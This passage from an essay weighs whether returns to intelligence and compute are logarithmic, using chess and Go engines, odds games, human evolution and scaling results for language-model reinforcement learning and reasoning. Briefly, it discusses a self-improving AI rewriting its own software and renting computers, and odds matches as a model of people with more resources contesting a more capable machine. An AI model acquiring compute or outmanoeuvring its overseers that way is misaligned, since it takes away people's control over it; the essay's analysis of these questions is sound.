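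Some historical evidence also points to growth that speeds up. In a comment on Felten's first post, Paul Christiano disputes the claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. He writes that the human population's growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%, and that most measures of human output behaved similarly over long periods. An exponent above 1 would produce this pattern. Christiano expects growth to slow eventually, but he thinks the open question is whether it could first reach 10% or even 100% a year.

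### Yudkowsky's reply from software and evolution

Five years before Felten's posts, Yudkowsky wrote that in chess, as in most fields where computers are visibly improving, modern software on a ten-year-old computer would do better than ten-year-old software on a modern one. He added that chess programmers achieved this with far less effort than Intel puts into faster chips. Hippke's later comparison of two Stockfish versions supports the first claim, since better software saved more compute than faster processors added.

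This shows that an AI might improve itself without waiting for new hardware, but it doesn't refute Felten, who already counts better algorithms among the inputs that grew exponentially. If software and hardware together improved exponentially and Elo rose only linearly, then Elo grew with the logarithm of their combined improvement.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against logarithmic returns comes from human evolution. He argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much hardware as the last, he says, the evolutionary record should look very different. Brains also grew as they became more efficient, even though a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A species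 that gained little from further thinking would have kept a smaller brain and saved the energy.

He admits that this gives almost no numbers. Part of the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from language and large populations, which let people build on each other's discoveries, and an AI might not get another gain of that kind. The argument from evolution also has the same problem with scales as the argument from chess. We have no scale for comparing the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, so we can't say whether intelligence rose linearly, exponentially or in some other way. The comparison of brain sizes is more useful because it shows that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

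Yudkowsky also doubts that any past curve would hold once machines did the research. Human researchers did not become much smarter while improving computers. If computers take over the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and he expects an AI either to get stuck early or to improve faster and faster. Felten's equation also includes this feedback, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how strong it is.

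### Fifty years in chess and a few days in Go

A related dispute is over how long AI takes to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best. Yudkowsky argues that all human brains are so similar, compared with those of other animals, that an AI might pass through the whole human range very quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by Katja Grace, finds, however, that chess programs took about 49 years. A program from 1957 was rated about 800, the level of a beginner, and in 2006 Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person has had. The start date is uncertain because Grace found no source for the early ratings.

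Progress in Go looks much faster if we count only the last stretch. According to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game as of September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero later went from random play to surpassing that version of AlphaGo in 36 hours. People who expect fast progress point out that this happened even though Go programs also have logarithmic returns to compute.

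The two cases are easier to reconcile if we separate skill from calendar time. On a straight line,

years in the human range = (width of the range / slope) × years per tenfold increase in compute

A program must gain 2,082 points to rise from a rating of 800 to 2,882, the highest human rating. At the historical slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that takes 8.6 tenfold increases. Chess programs' compute grew by 38% a year, or tenfold every seven years, so this would take about 60 years. That roughly matches Grace's 49 years, but the match isn't independent evidence, because the slope comes from much the same history. In a single training run on fixed hardware, by contrast, total compute grows tenfold between the first hour and the tenth, and tenfold again by the hundredth. A program can therefore cross a wide range of ratings in days with the same logarithmic returns.

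Neither figure directly measures how fast a self-improving AI would progress. The 49 years include the time people needed to invent better methods and build faster machines, and the 36 hours leave out the years DeepMind spent developing AlphaGo. According to Alexander, Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. An AI that had to wait for new generations of chips would progress more like chess programs did. Yudkowsky instead expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its software and rent existing computers, which would make its progress more like the Go case.

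Alexander also asks why the human range in chess is so wide if human brains are so alike. One of his explanations is that the brain evolved for other work and plays chess very inefficiently, like a powerful gaming computer doing arithmetic on a calculator that a child has built out of Minecraft blocks. A weak player would then be using only a tiny part of the brain's capacity, and the range might be narrower for skills the brain evolved for. But Alexander points out that self-driving cars, too, had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best, although driving relies on vision and movement, which the brain did evolve for.

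He also considers the possibility that people really do differ enormously in intelligence. AI would then have a long way to go from average to outstanding human ability. Evolution would also have produced a huge increase in intelligence in a short time, so increasing it further might be easy. He doesn't settle on an explanation.

### Perfect play, small edges and missing pieces

In his third post, Felten added that chess ratings must soon stop rising because programs were approaching perfect play. Suppose a player errs in 1% of positions and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then makes an average of one mistake every two games, so at least half of its games contain no mistakes. If it scores 50% in those games against a perfect opponent and loses all the others, it scores at least 25% overall, so a perfect player would be rated at most about 190 points higher. Citing Kenneth Regan's research,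 Felten put perfect play at about 3,600, with Stockfish at about 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. Ratings had historically risen by 50 points a year, so he expected progress to level off within a few years.

Felten thought Stockfish had 200 points left to gain, but it has gained more than that since Stockfish 11, which came out two years after his post. This holds even in long games, though ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable. The limit on playing strength also comes from the rules of chess, so it doesn't show how much better than people a machine could become at research.

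A small advantage in skill can also matter more than a flattening curve suggests, because many contests consist of a long series of decisions. A player who wins 55% of single rounds leads by only 35 Elo points. If the rounds are independent, that player wins the majority of 101 rounds 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 rounds 99.9% of the time. Small differences already add up this way within a chess game. In Felten's example, a mistake in 1% of positions can spoil up to half of all games. The calculation applies poorly where one decision matters far more than the rest, or where an early mistake affects everything after it.

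Skill can also make up for a shortage of resources. Chess players can test this with odds games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the best earlier result in official matches against grandmasters at one time control. The engine Komodo Dragon played three matches without one of its knights, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10.

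Developers working with Leela Chess Zero then tuned its search for odds games and later trained special networks for them. Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team reports in *LeelaKnightOdds* (2023) that on one day the program gave knight odds in slow blitz games to players rated over 2,350, himself included, and scored ten wins and a draw. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler later looked at a month of its games without the queenside knight. He reports that it scored between 92% and 93% in bullet, blitz and rapid games against opponents with an average rating of 2,389, for a performance rating of 2,818.

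Leela Chess Zero can also play with larger handicaps. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) estimated that a new version playing without a rook would perform in rapid games like a person with an official rating between 2,300 and 2,500. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that no human won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess with Stockfish, and that some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. In another series, Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that strong grandmasters such as Jeffery Xiong can beat it in blitz at these odds, but average grandmasters can't.

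These results depend heavily on the opponent. A perfect player or any strong engine would win every game with an extra rook, so Leela can win only against opponents who make mistakes. It also plays to cause those mistakes. According to Lichess, it avoids exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens its position, because people often go wrong later in a complicated position. Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves. Part of Leela's success therefore comes from adapting to human weaknesses, which an ordinary rating against other engines doesn't measure.

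An odds match is a reasonable model of a contest where one side has more skill, the other has more resources, and both must follow the same rules. It shows that a lead in resources that would decide a game between equals may not be enough against a much stronger player. But the person in an odds match can't ask for help, consult another engine or stop the game, and Leela can't recover its missing rook by acting outside the game. The pieces also have fixed powers, whereas in the real world a more capable side might find new uses for what it has. Because odds matches leave out these advantages for both sides, we can't use them to estimate how much of a resource advantage people would need against a more intelligent machine.

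### Closed games and open problems

The rules of chess are fixed, so no discovery adds a new kind of move. In science and engineering, one discovery often makes others possible, which would steepen the returns to intelligence or at least delay the point where they level off. Yudkowsky takes this view, citing writing and the printing press as past examples and the ability to rewrite one's own source code as another possible one. Felten expects flatter returns, arguing that attempts to turn computing power into things people value, such as better health, all seem to have sharply diminishing returns. Both could be right, since there may be much left to discover even if each discovery is harder than the last.

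A chess program can also play millions of games against itself, and every simulated game is exactly like a real one. Most research needs experiments, which take time and money, so the returns to more thinking would level off. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He writes that an intelligence needs experiments and prototypes to turn its thoughts into results. He expects something like curing death to take many generations of experiments on living organisms, however intelligent the researcher.

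Yudkowsky agrees that faster thinking would do little for particle physics, which has to wait for accelerators, but argues that it would help a great deal in mathematics, which needs almost no equipment. He notes that most laboratories close at night so the researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are the bottleneck there, not instruments. If thinking became fast enough, equipment would become the bottleneck. He expects investment would then move to better equipment, but concedes that building it takes longer than rewriting software.

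He also suggested that an AI able to predict protein structures by thought alone might soon develop molecular nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules). DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, and no such technology has followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he was writing about a general intelligence.

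A chess player also faces exactly one opponent, who tries to undo every advantage. Scientists face no such opponent in nature, so a solved problem stays solved and later researchers can build on the solution. That would steepen the returns, except that the easiest problems tend to be solved first. In business or politics, many opponents can combine their efforts, which might flatten the returns for any one competitor.

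Yudkowsky doubts that adding more people helps much. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. In a later footnote, Yudkowsky admits that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably. Even if he had not, the game would show the limits of people who can share ideas only through speech and writing. Yudkowsky thinks copies of an AI could share skills directly and would therefore gain more from working together.

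Finally, a chess program always learns whether it has won, which is why it can train without a teacher. Andrew Johnson, a commenter on Felten's first post, doubts that this would work for open-ended problems, because they rarely have an "oracle" to check a program's answers. Without reliable feedback, a program would gain less from extra compute. This problem should matter less in fields where answers are much easier to check than to find, such as mathematics with formal proofs, and more where the result of a decision takes years to appear.

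## Whether language models and agents follow the same curve

Mathematics problems with known answers give a language model much the same feedback that a finished game gives a chess program. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Developers can plot the model's accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, or against the length of the trained model's reasoning before it answers.

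### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such measurements. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the pass rate R to the training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

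R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the paper's best training recipe, so the model makes 10% of its total gain by a third of C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid.

The formula can be rearranged:

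(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

If the floor is 0 and the ceiling 100%, the left side is the odds of a correct answer, and the odds grow as a power of compute. Such an S-shaped curve can be a straight line in Elo drawn on another scale, as with a game program's score against a fixed opponent. But the fitted ceiling for the best recipe was 61%, so these models were levelling off for a reason other than running out of problems to solve.

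Khatri and colleagues tested what moved the ceiling and what only changed how quickly the model approached it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
| A newer training objective | Much higher ceiling |
| Reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each training batch | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
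| A much larger model | Higher ceiling, and it beats the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute |
| Writing new answers while the model is being updated | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| A different way of rescaling rewards | Little change |

The arithmetic matters because one group of processors generates the answers and another updates the model. Small rounding differences between the two groups give the same token slightly different probabilities, and training is very sensitive to this mismatch.

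These effects also depended on one another, so a change that raises the ceiling in one set-up may do little in another. When the researchers started from the finished recipe and undid one change at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it.

Each of these curves describes one model trained in one way. In Hex, single runs like these levelled off even though the frontier across runs stayed straight. The result for the larger model suggests that a frontier drawn across model sizes would keep rising, but Khatri and colleagues did not fit one. For their longest run, they fitted a curve to the data from about 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000, which tests the curve over only one further doubling of compute.

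### Straight lines over short ranges

Over a short range of compute, it is hard to tell whether performance has a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against log compute to the performance of a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted almost perfectly over the first 200 training steps. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version trained on mathematics and coding fell below it and flattened, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both versions started from the same model and used the same method, so the choice of practice problems was enough to change which curve fitted better.

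This makes reports of straight lines weak evidence that returns will stay steady. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported a straight line in April 2026 for its Muse Spark model's training scores plotted against training steps.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also fitted a straight line because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to play chess. The models first learned from human games written as text, then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was right.

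The share of puzzles solved at the first attempt rose by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. That amount was larger for models with longer pretraining, and a model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The slope therefore depends partly on the model that enters reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

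With 16 attempts per puzzle, however, the larger chess models hardly improved, and some got slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training made the model more reliable at the methods it already used most, but on a sample of 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

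That is only part of the effect, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that never appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Even so, the curve for the same model could rise or fall depending on how many attempts it is allowed.

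### Thinking time and the cost of a straight line

Most public measurements of the effect of thinking time come from charts that AI companies release with their models. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared two that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. By Ord's reading, 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

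Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. In a game against a fixed opponent, the same change in the odds of winning would be a gain of 482 Elo points, or about 240 per tenfold increase in thinking and 120 per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The figure for thinking is almost the same as the historical slope for chess programs, but this is a coincidence, because the slope depends on which problems are in the test. A test that mixes easy and hard problems gives a shallower curve than one whose problems are all equally hard.

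Comparing the two kinds of compute avoids this difficulty, because it only requires finding the amounts of each that give equal accuracy. For OpenAI's models, ten times as much reinforcement learning had the same effect as about three times as much thinking. In Hex, ten times as much training had the same effect as fifteen times as much search. Relative to thinking or search, training therefore helped OpenAI's models much less than it helped Hex programs, though the Hex figure covers all of a program's training and Ord's figure for OpenAI's models covers only the stage after pretraining.

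Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, another of Ord's essays, argues that the straight lines on such charts make poor returns look impressive. The compute needed for equal steps in accuracy grows exponentially, as it does for equal steps in rating. Felten's argument about chess depends on a similar reading of a straight line.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only because reinforcement learning started so small. In Ord's example, raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by about 9%. Once it equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. On a chart against total training compute, accuracy would therefore rise steeply and then much more slowly, even if it had followed a straight line against reinforcement-learning compute throughout.

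Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. He reasons that the original jump took 100 times as much pretraining, that 1,000 times as much thinking would have the same effect, and that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does. He attributes the second step partly to Jones, but in Jones's Hex results each tenfold increase in training was worth only fifteen times as much thinking. At that rate, the 1,000 becomes 225 and the million becomes about 50,000. Either increase is far out of reach for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mainly from longer thinking, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

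### Falling prices and better recipes

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, replies that the price of any given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that prices generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in thinking would cost the original price after two to three years.

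The saving may be smaller in real use. Epoch AI points out that developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and that these models do especially well on tests but tend to be brittle. As in chess, falling prices help most when the user needs a fixed level of skill, and a user who always wants the best available answers still has to pay for the longest thinking.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and each line is based on a few points. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, from four to two, so 100 times as much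 compute would be enough instead of 10,000 times. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the recipe, it is a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning will need in general.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects more broadly that logarithmic returns can still produce steady progress if effective compute grows exponentially. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year and better hardware multiplies it by a further 1.4, it grows tenfold every 1.6 years without any increase in spending. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord accepts that the gains have been steady but says that the exponential growth in inputs behind them can't last forever, so the disagreement is mostly about how long that growth can continue.

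### Test scores, the Epoch index and task length

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because a percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, whatever happens to skill. Zheng and colleagues found that a regular trend can be missing from a score even when the score is far from its maximum. Their video-game programs followed nearly straight lines in Elo, but in Craftax a straight line did not fit the average game score, because the game's rewards don't rise evenly as a program learns. Elo was easier to predict, but they acknowledge that it doesn't measure how well a program does the task.

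The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get around the limits of single tests by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original statistical model. A model with capability C_m has an expected score on benchmark b of

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

where D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

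This is nearly the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Both scales have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, scores 150. A 100-point lead in Elo always means the same odds, but the same lead on the index means different odds on different benchmarks because α_b varies between them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version of the index adds a Bayesian model that gives an uncertainty range for each result.

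Ho and colleagues also measured capability against training compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models shared a training method and differed in size, which makes this one of the closest parallels to the game experiments. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by an average of 0.39 units per tenfold increase. GPT-5 is about one unit above the original GPT-4. The slopes for the three generations ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46, and each generation had only four models. A gain of 0.39 equals about 67 Elo points on the benchmark that defines the unit, where α_b is 1, and would equal about 270 on a benchmark where α_b was 4. The data don't show which Elo figure to compare with the slope in Hex.

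A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues' index underpredicted Claude models' performance on a coding benchmark and overpredicted it on one that used images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Elo ratings similarly can't represent cycles, in which player A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

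METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures an AI agent by its time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the agent completes at a chosen success rate. Hours are easier to understand than index points, and the scale has no built-in maximum. But people usually plot the horizon against a model's release date, and developers increase compute, improve their methods and collect better data over the same period, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

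Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. Combined with the Llama slopes, this implies that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about four times as long. The multiple ranges from roughly three to five and a half across the three generations. This estimate combines two uncertain fits, and nobody has measured the relationship directly.

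The dispute over Elo and playing strength also applies to the horizon, because the horizon's logarithm behaves like Elo and the horizon itself behaves like playing strength. An agent that can do four-hour tasks may or may not be four times as capable as one that can do one-hour tasks, depending on what the extra hours are worth.

The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that none of these scales measures capability in equal steps. It also questions the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began to rise nearly twice as fast that April, and they cite a similar change in METR's horizon, which went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. The post suggests that a shared flaw in measurement may explain both findings, so the two may not independently confirm each other.

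### The missing experiment

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares progress in games and language models by measuring both in standard deviations of human ability. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams, relative to human test-takers. For AlphaGo Zero, the post estimates a gain of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase, or nearer to one without search. That would make the curve steeper in Go, but the author calls the post speculative and read the Go figure by eye from a single training run. The comparison also depends on how much people differ at each task. If human Go players were closer in skill, the same improvement would span more standard deviations.

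Present evidence suggests that the curves for language models have a similar shape to those for game programs. Accuracy or capability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over one or two tenfold increases. Within a single training run, it levels off towards a ceiling that a larger model or a better training recipe can raise. It is unknown whether the slopes are steeper or shallower than in games, because each slope depends on the test as much as on the model.

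To compare language models and agents with game-playing AI, researchers would need to keep one training method fixed, increase compute by several orders of magnitude, choose the best model size at each step, and use a task with no maximum score. For example, they might have models write programs and measure how fast the programs run, or set the models' solutions against one another and against outside solutions. Zheng and colleagues came closest to the first half of this design, but they tested small networks in two video games, and they doubt that every task has a regular curve.
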